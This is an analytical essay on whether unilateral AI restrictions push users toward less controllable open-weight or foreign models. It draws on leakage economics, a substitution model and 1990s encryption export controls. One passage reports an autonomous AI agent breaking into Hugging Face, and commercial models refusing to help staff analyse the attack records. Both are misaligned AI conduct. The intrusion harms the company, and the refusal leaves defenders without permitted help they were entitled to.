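# Do Unilateral National Restrictions on AI Push Users Toward Less Controllable Alternatives?

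## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Governments restrict artificial intelligence (AI) for reasons such as keeping a dangerous capability from an adversary or making sellers meet safety or privacy rules before offering products to the public. A restriction is unilateral when one country, or the European Union acting as one jurisdiction, limits access to a technology that other countries still allow or supply. People who lose access may therefore be able to switch to an alternative. A common objection to unilateral restrictions is that people switch to worse systems, which nobody can supervise or withdraw.

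An older, weaker objection to unilateral restrictions is that they are futile when buyers can go elsewhere. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment to US export law barred unilateral national security controls on any item that buyers could get from foreign suppliers. Critics of AI restrictions go further and say that the restrictions do harm. Gomes (2026) gives the fullest scholarly version of this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He expects three results when a government severely restricts access to AI models "without governed alternatives": unofficial use through informal channels, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift in demand to providers outside Western rules. He writes that "activity migrates from partially auditable environments to ones where oversight is minimal."

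Put as strongly as possible, the claim runs like this. A country cuts people off from a well-supervised AI model at a time when foreign models of nearly the same quality are free to download. Most of those people take the foreign model. Once they have it, no government or company can watch what they do with it or recall it, so the country that acted ends up with less control over advanced AI than it had before. The argument has four links and needs all of them:

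1. The restriction binds: some people who would have used the technology through its ordinary, supervised channel lose that channel.
2. Those people evade the rule or switch to something else, and few of them simply stop.
3. What they turn to is less controllable than what they lost.
4. The control lost this way outweighs whatever the restriction gained.

Someone can accept three of these links and still reject the conclusion. A rule that moves a million people from one supervised chatbot to another satisfies the first two links but does not reduce control. A rule that pushes a few thousand people to unsupervised models might still be worth having if it also keeps a serious weapon from a hostile state for a year. Economists express this trade-off as a break-even condition, meaning how much use can leak away before the rule stops being worthwhile.

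### Four kinds of restriction and the people they reach

An export control limits what a country's own firms may provide to foreigners, which now includes access to a running AI model. Most of the people it affects live abroad, but a foreign engineer in California can also fall under it, because US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. It is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question over the internet. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in Harvard Law Review, argues that this is doubtful because the user never receives the model itself and the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. An export control can also affect people it does not legally cover. When the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic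 to deny two models to foreigners in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both from everyone for 18 days.

An access ban, by contrast, stops people inside a country from using a product or service. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, one camp in Washington wanted to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models in the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether such a ban would actually prevent their use. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, asked how it would apply to a US company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version that an American startup improves and someone later hosts in Europe.

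Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. It applies to organisations that hold such data, such as banks and hospitals, and only to their work with that data. For that work, they cannot lawfully use a foreign AI service that has no data centre in the country, but they can use a downloaded model that runs on their own premises. Such a law can therefore steer users toward downloadable models even if its drafters never considered AI.

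Conditions on sale are duties that a seller must meet to serve a market, such as testing, documentation or limits on tying products together. The EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act impose such conditions. Users lose the product only if the seller withholds it. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a May 2026 commentary from a Washington technology think tank, cites Microsoft, which delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the Digital Markets Act required. Some sellers change the product instead, in which case the restriction displaces no users.

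### Where displaced use goes

Displaced use is use of a product that no longer goes through the ordinary, supervised channel because of a restriction. Some of it stops altogether. Some continues through evasion, in which people reach the same product by a hidden or indirect route, such as a borrowed account, software that disguises their location, or a subsidiary abroad. The rest becomes substitution, in which people switch to a different product. The leakage rate is the share of displaced use that continues through evasion or substitution.

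A high leakage rate can include many requests that companies still supervise, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ban displaces 1,000 requests a day to one hosted chatbot. Users send 200 of them to the same chatbot through disguised connections, move 450 to other models and give up on 350. The leakage rate is 65%. But the chatbot's owner still sees the 200 disguised requests and can refuse them, although it no longer knows which country they come from. If 300 of the 450 go to another company's hosted chatbot, that company sees those as well. Only 150 requests, 15% of the original 1,000, reach a model that nobody supervises.

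Evasion is more damaging with hardware, because no supplier can switch off a smuggled chip the way an AI company can close an account. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the US Senate, the former national security official Feith (2026) cited an estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Such figures are good evidence that determined buyers evade controls, but much weaker evidence of what happens to supervision when the restricted product is a service.

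Leakage rates also weight all use equally. Researchers usually measure AI use in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one, so a token used for a recipe counts the same as one used to break into a power grid. Gomes grants that some displacement would persist even if governments offered well-supervised alternatives, because some actors specifically want to escape oversight. If the leakage rate were 5%, most of the displaced use could come from these actors.

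Every such figure depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restriction. If a startup was going to move to a cheaper Chinese model next month anyway, its move should not be attributed to this month's ban. Since nobody observes the counterfactual, the best evidence comes from natural experiments, which compare people affected by an event outside the researchers' control, such as a sudden ban, with people who were unaffected.

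### Hosted and open-weight models

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the models on large amounts of text and other data. Using a model requires running it on a computer, and control over its use depends first on whose computer that is.

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. Users reach it through an app or website, or connect other software to it through a programming interface (an API), while its weights, the parameters learned in training, stay with the provider. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall them once they are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It warns against calling such models "open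 source", since a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data and code.

A provider that hosts its model keeps several controls over it. It can monitor use, and Anthropic, for instance, required 30 days' retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could investigate misuse. It can refuse requests, using filters that it can tighten overnight for every user. It can also check who its customers are, close the accounts of those who break its terms, and withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds rate limits and the detection of anomalous activity, and points out that once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. A developer may ship filters alongside the weights, but users can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight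 AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers also cannot trace a released model's use, detect patterns of abuse or attribute a particular misuse to its source.

A host's controls are far from perfect. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspected no provider could currently make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", methods of getting around its safeguards. A fair comparison should therefore weigh controls that sometimes fail against having no controls.

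The two categories also overlap. Most people who use an open-weight model don't need to download it, because cloud companies will run it for them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) counted at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, that offered the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Amazon can monitor its own customers and cut them off, as it could with any hosted model, but those customers can then go to another host or download the weights.

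### Controllable by whom?

Controllability is the ability of a named party to monitor, limit, correct or withdraw a system. The party must be named because switching models can raise control for one party and lower it for another, for example when a company outside the United States leaves an American hosted model for a Chinese open-weight one.

| Who wants control | American model, hosted by its developer | Chinese open-weight model, hosted by a US cloud company | Chinese open-weight model on the company's own computers |
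|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Can monitor, refuse, close accounts, withdraw | Has no hold on the copy; can hold back later versions | Has no hold on the copy; can hold back later versions |
| The US government | Can order the developer to act | Can order the host to act, but not recall other copies | Has almost no hold |
| The company's own government | Can block the service, but needs foreign help to see inside it | Much the same | Can inspect and regulate the company, if it knows where to look |
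| The company itself | Depends on the developer's decisions | Can change hosts | Can alter, audit or switch off its copy |

The top two rows support the claim that restrictions push users toward less controllable systems. The bottom row points the other way, and many users of open-weight models choose them for that reason. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, says that the original developer cannot control released weights but that they give customers more control. Governments outside the United States take a similar view. Canada could not control the hosted American model, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, said after the June 2026 order that "it is never a good idea to have one option," as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported.

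The user's control also has limits. Running the largest open-weight models takes money and expertise that small organisations lack. Users also control only the copy they have. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that an organisation can keep and retrain that copy, but may get stuck with it if the original developer closes the next version or changes its licence. This is a realistic possibility with Chinese models. In autumn 2026 China proposed its own AI export controls, and *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow of models if it wished.

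When users switch to a service hosted by a Chinese company, control passes to Chinese authorities rather than disappearing. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), public AI services in China must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. Washington may dislike this shift, but it is hard to call it a loss of control over AI in general.

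Which party's control matters depends on what the restriction was for. If the fear is that hackers will use AI to help with an attack, the user's control is the problem, and nothing offsets the developer's loss of control. If the fear is that an AI system will malfunction while running a hospital's records, a competent hospital that can shut down its own copy has a real safeguard, perhaps a better one than a distant provider could offer. Evidence about open-weight adoption cannot be judged good or bad for control until it is clear which danger is meant.

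### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

Critics of export controls make the claim most directly. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July 2026 that such controls show other countries the risk of relying on the United States and "push them to embrace Chinese open-source models." ITIF makes a similar argument about the digital rules of America's allies, which it says weaken US firms and leave a gap for China to fill. The industry letter warns that premature restrictions on open models would drive innovation overseas. Some signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Gomes has no such stake, but his evidence is indirect. It consists largely of chip smuggling, the growth of open models, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their employers had prohibited, none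 of which measures what users do when a government restricts a model.

Critics of the claim dispute different parts of it. Feith, speaking in June 2026, denied that controls drive China to build substitutes, since Beijing wanted self-reliance long before them: "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it." He was talking about chips, which take years to replace, and his argument applies poorly to models that a user can download in an afternoon. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the June order before Congress by saying his department had weighed the risks of the model's spread. His defense addresses what a restriction gains but not where the users went.

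*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compared patent applications before and after three large EU rule packages, including the AI Act, and found no absolute fall in European innovation after any of them. It also found a net flow of AI talent from the United States to the EU, and that strict regulation could explain only about 2% of the transatlantic gap in research spending. This is useful evidence against the idea that rules drive an industry abroad, but it covers only inventors and firms, and a country can keep both while its residents switch to models made elsewhere.

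## What economic theory predicts about displaced use

Economists have studied this kind of shift most closely in climate policy. When one country puts a price on carbon, its steel becomes more expensive, some buyers turn to mills abroad, and emissions rise there. This is called carbon leakage, and the leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. At a rate of 30%, a country that cuts 100 tonnes causes 30 extra tonnes elsewhere, so global emissions still fall by 70 tonnes.

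### Predicted and observed carbon leakage

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps emissions and firms trade permits. Twenty-five of them used economic models to predict leakage rates, which ranged from −8.25% to 90% and averaged about 27%. A negative rate means that emissions abroad fall too, for instance because foreign firms copy cleaner technology. Predicted leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional 10% of global emissions that a scheme covered. One study put leakage through trade at 28% if the EU acted alone and 3% if China joined it.

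Studies of what happened after governments introduced these schemes found less leakage than models had predicted. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* reports that this is usually the case. Chen and colleagues pooled the results of such studies and could not distinguish the effect on international trade from zero. The effect on electricity trade between American states was larger but uncertain. The only clear effect was on investment, as firms under a carbon price put more money into places without one. This happened within about three years in China's pilot schemes, where the price averaged only $5 a tonne. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage rates for manufacturing from data, with a median of about 3% and an average of 14%. The average is higher because leakage is heavy in a few cases,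 especially in small open economies and industries such as basic metals.

Predicted and observed leakage differ partly because the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits, which shielded them from most of the carbon price. Part of the gap also comes from the methods. In past data, it is hard to separate the effects of a carbon price from those of a recession, and studies of such data cannot measure total leakage across an economy. Many models assume that capital does not move between countries, so they omit the investment effect.

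This record is reason to doubt confident forecasts that AI restrictions will cause mass displacement, but the low observed rates do not apply directly to AI. Moving steel production takes new plants and shipping contracts, whereas a user can download an AI model from another country at almost no cost. AI is therefore more like the investment case, where leakage did appear, or even more prone to leakage.

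A carbon leakage rate can exceed 100%. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that in this case each tonne a country cuts leads to more than a tonne elsewhere, so the policy raises global emissions. The leakage rate for displaced AI use cannot exceed 100%, because it counts uses, not harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but some AI requests are more dangerous than others, so a test of whether a restriction backfires has to weight each use by its harm.

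### When a restriction backfires

Suppose a restriction displaces 1,000 uses a day from a supervised product, and the average harm from one of them is r_c. Before the rule, total harm was 1,000 × r_c. After it, a share e of the uses continues through evasion, with average harm r_e, and a share s moves to substitutes, with average harm r_s. The rest stops and does no harm. The new total is 1,000 × (e·r_e + s·r_s), so the restriction lowers harm only if

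e·r_e + s·r_s < r_c

In an invented example, r_c is 1. Evasion is slightly more harmful, at 1.2, because the provider no longer knows where the user is, and substitutes are three times as harmful as the original because nobody supervises them. If 20% of displaced use evades the rule and 30% moves to substitutes, the sum is 0.24 + 0.90 = 1.14, so harm rises 14% even though half the use has stopped. If only 20% moves to substitutes, the sum is 0.84 and the rule reduces harm. With evasion still at 20%, the rule breaks even when about 25% of displaced use moves to substitutes.

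That point depends heavily on r_s, the number people know least about. At r_s = 2 the rule would still help with 37% substituting, but at r_s = 5 it would backfire at 16%. Tests of how easily people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models help estimate r_s, but it also depends on where people go. In the earlier hypothetical chatbot ban, 200 of 1,000 requests evaded the ban, 300 moved to another supervised chatbot and 150 reached an unsupervised model. With harms of 1.2, 1 and 3 respectively, the sum is 0.24 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.99, so the rule still helps slightly despite 65% leakage.

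The effect of a ban also depends on which users leak. Suppose ten of 1,000 users cause all the harm, 100 units each, so that r_c is again 1. A ban leads 900 harmless users to quit. The other 90 harmless users and all ten harmful ones move to an unsupervised model, where the harmful ones do twice as much damage. The leakage rate is only 10% (s = 0.1), but total harm doubles because r_s is 20. If the ten harmful users instead needed the restricted product because nothing else was good enough for their purpose, a ban could remove all the harm while 90% of ordinary use leaked.

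The condition covers only harm from displaced use. It leaves out a restriction's harm to ordinary users who stop using the product, and its other benefits, such as keeping a technical lead over a hostile state. It also doesn't apply where a seller changes its product to comply, sometimes worldwide (the "Brussels effect"), because users then don't have to leave.

### What makes people switch

The substitution share rises when a close substitute exists, when switching is easy, when the substitute is cheap and when the restriction lasts. Economists' closest measure of it is the diversion ratio, the share of customers leaving one product who go to a particular rival. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) offers some of the first evidence on diversion between large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds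 of models through one connection. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell, but use of the DeepSeek and OpenAI models in the comparison did not visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without drawing users from any obvious rival. Models with similar test scores may therefore not be close substitutes for their users.

In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) measured the divide between open and closed models by estimating how much demand for one product rises when the price of another rises by 1%. The average rise was 0.126% when both products were open or both were closed, and 0.008% when one was open and the other closed, about 15 times smaller. The data covered 27 weeks to February 2026. The margin of error for the ratio ran from about 10 to 49, so the divide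 exists on this marketplace, but its exact size is uncertain.

If this pattern held under a ban on one closed model, most people who switched would go to another closed model and stay under supervision. But the pattern comes from small price changes. A rule that cut a country off from all American closed models would leave its users few closed alternatives. Even those who moved to an open model on OpenRouter would still have a host.

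Price affects the choice of model less than one might expect. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet took only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, suggests that developers don't build on many nearly free open models because they are not reliable enough or don't suit any particular job well enough. But these users had better closed models available. If a restriction removed those, a cheap model that was not good enough before may become the best one left.

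Switching costs also discourage users from changing models. In any given month, more than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model, and most of the others still sent over 90% of their use to one. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that customers usually buy a service rather than a model. They get the model bundled with other software, under a contract they trust, and the weights alone can't replace that. Limited serving capacity also restricts substitution. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it paused new subscriptions. Kimi K3 was not the cheapest option either. A standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on it, compared with $5,631 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $640 on Grok 4.5, a faster closed model from the United States.

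Most of these obstacles shrink over time as firms rewrite software, sign new contracts and add computers. Fradkin found that use of a newly released model settled within a few weeks, which suggests that developers who reach models through a marketplace can switch about that fast. A bank or a ministry will take longer, so a restriction of a few days shows only how the quickest users respond.

### Substitutes that a restriction creates

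The analysis so far takes the available substitutes as given, but a restriction can also lead firms to build new ones by creating customers for them. Suppose, hypothetically, that displaced customers spend $40 million a month, and that a rival could win a quarter of that spending and keep half of it as profit. The rival would earn $5 million a month and recover a $100 million development cost in 20 months. It would therefore build the substitute if firms expected the rule to last five years, but not if they expected it to last a few months. The substitute would stay on the market after the government lifted the rule. Repeated short restrictions could have the same effect as a long one if customers start paying for a fallback.

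Gomes cites the R1 model, which DeepSeek built under American chip controls, as evidence that restrictions do not prevent capable rivals. Taboga reports that technical commentators partly attribute R1's low cost to engineering ingenuity under those controls, but notes that most of the cost figures came from DeepSeek and that later analysts doubted them. R1 shows that chip controls failed to stop a near-frontier model, but it is much weaker evidence that they caused one, since DeepSeek might have built the same model, or a better one, with more chips. Feith's argument that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway fully applies here. Studies of investment leakage under climate policy are better evidence for the general mechanism, because they compared firms and regions with a carbon price to others without one.

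### Commey's model: who waits longest

The backfire condition does not account for time, which Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In the model, a laboratory with an AI system useful for both attack and defence must choose between controlled access and releasing the weights. Although the choice in the model is the laboratory's, a government that makes a laboratory cut people off imposes the same kind of wait on them.

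Commey divides the system's potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign model. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, often lack those options. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and act mainly when access is easy.

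Under restriction, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time with a constant rate λ, so a group still searching has the same chance of success next week however long it has already waited. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having a substitute by time t is 1 − exp(−λt). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Commey sets λ at 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and at 0.70 for defenders, about 1.43 years. The probability of having a substitute after one year is therefore 61% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders.

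| Time under restriction | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Access that release would add for adversaries | Access that release would add for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | 62 points | 70 points |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 39 points | 50 points |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 15 points | 25 points |

Adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders, but defenders still find one first in about 42% of cases. Commey's Proposition 1 measures the adversaries' advantage over the whole future by adding up the time each group has access, discounting later years at a rate ρ. The total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. At his discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73% of the total they would have had with access from the first day, and defenders get 67%. The total rises with λ, so restriction favours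 whichever group finds substitutes faster.

Proposition 2 concerns what release would add at a given date. Release raises everyone's probability of access to 100%, so a group's gain is the probability that it doesn't already have access, exp(−λt), multiplied by q, the system's usefulness to that group. If the system is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, release adds more for defenders at every date, as the last two columns show, because adversaries are more likely to have access already.

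Commey also explains the rates by how hard each group chooses to look for a substitute. A group looks harder when it values access more, or when effort is more effective or less burdensome. This is the demand-side version of the rival who builds a substitute for profit. In his equation, a group that would soon get a substitute anyway gains little from extra effort, so the most extra searching comes from people who would otherwise wait a long time.

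The same arithmetic can show how harm changes over time in the backfire example. Suppose 20% of displaced use evades the restriction at once, and the other 80% keeps looking for a substitute at the defenders' rate of 0.70 a year. With the same invented harms as before, daily harm starts at 0.24, compared with 1 before the restriction, and passes 1 after about six and a half months. Enough harm has been avoided by then that total harm stays below what it would have been without the restriction until about month 14. Lifting the restriction after six months would therefore reduce total harm, provided the users came back, while keeping it for two years would increase it.

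### The case for controlled access

Commey stresses that faster substitution by adversaries does not by itself justify release. Release also reaches opportunistic attackers, who almost never find a substitute under restriction and so gain almost the full usefulness of the system, far more than either of the other groups. Restriction can therefore fail against a foreign intelligence service and still be worthwhile because it stops thousands of amateurs. Controlled access also lets a laboratory correct a mistake, which release does not.

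Release can add more capability for adversaries than for defenders even when adversaries substitute faster. In an example from Commey, adversaries substitute four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5), but the system is five times as useful to them. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

He then compared four policies by computer: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. At his baseline values, early access for defenders did best even though adversaries were faster. It narrowly beat release with safeguards, and controlled access came third. A head start only helps if defenders use it in time. At his baseline speeds, a one-year head start gives a defender a 70% chance of putting protection in place before the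 adversary finds a substitute. With slow defenders and quick adversaries (rates of 0.5 and 4), the chance falls to 11%.

Commey reran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values, and controlled access was best in 18% of them. That share was 25% for the quarter of adversaries slowest to find a substitute and 13% for the fastest quarter. It was 2.5% with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% with the most. In this model, the harm from opportunistic misuse by amateurs therefore matters more than how quickly adversaries find a substitute, although most public argument about withholding concerns adversaries.

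### How much the assumptions matter

In Commey's model, adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. In reality, one event often gives both groups a substitute, as when a Chinese developer publishes a strong open-weight model that anyone can download immediately. In a hypothetical variation, the overall rates stay at 0.95 and 0.70, but shared events contribute 0.60 to each. The probability that each group has a substitute after a year is unchanged, so Propositions 1 and 2 still hold. But the probability that adversaries have one while defenders don't falls from 30% to 15%, which weakens much of the argument that withholding disarms defenders.

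The constant rate is doubtful too, because it implies that a group still looking for a substitute is as likely to find one in the first month as in any later month. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, on cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern holds generally, a new closed model has almost no substitutes for the first few months, and then everyone who can run one gets it at about the same time. Some groups won't be able to, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, which a state agency can find and a small hospital can't.

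Access in the economic model is all or nothing, while real substitutes are good for some tasks and useless for others. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained live attack code. They finished the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. GLM 5.2 was an adequate substitute for reading attack records, but that is little evidence of whether it could have found a new vulnerability in the company's software. The case also shows that displacement to an uncontrolled model can reduce harm when the displaced user is a defender, which means r_s is below r_c in the backfire condition.

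The largest weakness is that nobody has measured the rates. Commey calls his values illustrative and lists the time each group needs to find a substitute among six unmeasured quantities. If the two rates were swapped, every comparison above between adversaries and defenders would reverse. The policy rankings are nearly as fragile. Controlled access ranked first in 8% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges of his inputs and in 32% when he widened them. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

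## Encryption export controls in the 1990s: counts of foreign products

In the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. These limits give some evidence on how people find substitutes for a restricted technology, because foreigners could write encryption software themselves. Opponents of the limits counted the foreign encryption products and used the counts to argue that the policy had failed.

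### How the rules worked

American law treated encryption as a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department originally licensed almost all encryption exports under the Arms Export Control Act, which did not require officials to consider whether foreigners could buy the same products elsewhere. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, gives two purposes for the policy. Officials wanted to delay the spread and use abroad of strong encryption, which would hamper American intelligence agencies, and to see what companies were building, since firms had to show the government their products to get an export licence.

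The usual limit for general export was a 40-bit key. The simplest way to break a message is to try every possible key. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys, and each extra bit doubles the total. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that by January 1997 breaking one took three and a half hours. At that speed, breaking a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), would have taken 26 years, but a privacy group later did it in less than a day. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and supposed that it was a political compromise. The limit was 512 bits for the separate step in which two computers agree on a key, which uses different mathematics and needs much longer numbers.

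The government also wanted to be able to read strongly encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators who had legal authority. *Encryption Policy for the Global Information Infrastructure* (Hoffman, 1995) reports that public comments ran 318 to 2 against the plan. From 1996 the Clinton administration used export licences to encourage "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key. Firms that built it into their products could export them with keys of any length.

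That incentive did not last. The administration relaxed the rules almost every year until 2000:

| Rules issued | What firms could newly export |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | Key-recovery products of any strength; 56-bit products for two years, if the firm promised to develop key recovery |
| 1997–1998 | Strong encryption for banks and financial transactions |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products without the promise; strong encryption for insurers, health organisations, online merchants and American firms' subsidiaries |
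| January 2000 | Encryption of any strength to most non-government users outside seven states that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism, after a technical review |
| October 2000 | Easier exports to 23 countries, including EU members, with few distinctions between government and other users |

According to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), the remaining policy required product reviews before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

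The availability of comparable foreign products had little legal force during these years. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, he exempted it from the ordinary export-law provisions on such products. In his order, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* quotes, he stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable products existed abroad. The controls were only partly unilateral. All the main producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent, and in December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, agreed on common thresholds. But they applied the thresholds very differently, which allowed foreign firms to sell products that American firms couldn't.

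### One weak version for everyone

No rule limited the encryption Americans could use at home, yet many ended up with export-grade encryption. Netscape, which made one of the main web browsers, sold a boxed version with strong encryption in American shops and put a 40-bit version on the internet. The download was much easier to get, so many more Americans used it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers had to replace themselves if they wanted stronger encryption. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a free system for checking users' identities over a network, removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the export rules, including the part that checked identities, which was probably exempt.

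The National Research Council concluded that firms could write a second version of their software fairly cheaply. Marketing, supporting and maintaining two products cost more, and that cost grew with every type of computer the software ran on. American information technology firms made about half their sales abroad, so few had enough domestic demand for strong encryption to justify a separate version. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 followed the same pattern, in which an export control affects domestic users because of the seller's practical difficulties.

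Most firms designed products to fit the rules and never sought approval for stronger ones. In fiscal 1998 the Commerce Department approved 1,575 of 1,753 applications for encryption exports and denied 13. This low denial rate does not show that the policy had little effect, because firms that had already weakened their products had no reason to expect a denial.

This way of complying also limited displacement. Foreign companies could still buy an American word processor with weak encryption, and many did because they preferred the rest of the product. The control changed products more often than it took them off the foreign market. These customers stayed with American suppliers but were easier for everyone to spy on, including criminals and rival firms.

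### The survey of June 1999

For people who insisted on strong encryption, the alternative was a foreign product. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted these products in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a study done at George Washington University. They updated a database that the security firm Trusted Information Systems had kept from 1993 to December 1997. Over three weeks, they posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries.

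The researchers listed 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, and Germany's total had risen from 76 to 104. At least 167 products used algorithms that the researchers classed as strong, such as Triple DES and the Swiss-designed IDEA. They also counted 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries that made or distributed encryption products. They judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average.

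They also collected advertisements in which Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, promised "full strength cryptographic security with long keys and no backdoors", and the British firm JCP called the exportable American tools "crippled". India's defence research organisation warned a government vigilance body in January 1999 that exported American products were too weak to rely on, and the body replied that it might make financial institutions buy Indian software. These examples show that sellers and governments used the controls as an argument against American products, but not how many customers were persuaded.

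The best evidence that export controls helped some foreign firms win customers is Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994. An advisory committee to the US president described its rise in a 1998 report that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Its software ran on top of the browser and "topped up" a 40-bit connection to 128 bits for the length of the session. By 1998 Brokat had 250 employees, customers in the United States and, according to the committee, half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue by then, because the company had moved into other kinds of electronic commerce.

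Brokat's history fits the earlier example of a rival that enters because of a restriction and stays after it ends. The US government began allowing strong encryption for home banking in 1997, but Brokat already had the customers. Still, Hoffman and colleagues repeat the 50% figure without checking it, and German banks may have preferred a German supplier for reasons unrelated to key lengths. Brokat's position also wasn't permanent, since the firm became insolvent in 2001.

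Some American investment also moved abroad. By 1995, one American vendor had set up an independent laboratory overseas so that it could export from there. Hoffman and colleagues mention RSA and Sun among the firms that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad. This resembles the investment leakage in the climate studies.

### What the count can prove

The *New York Times* pointed out on the day of the survey's release that a count of products is not a count of users. The researchers presented the survey that day at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002). Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, testified that foreign products were often less widely used than reported and less secure than advertised. William Reinsch,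 who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, conceded that 128-bit encryption was available, or soon would be, but thought far fewer people used it than one would expect from the number of products.

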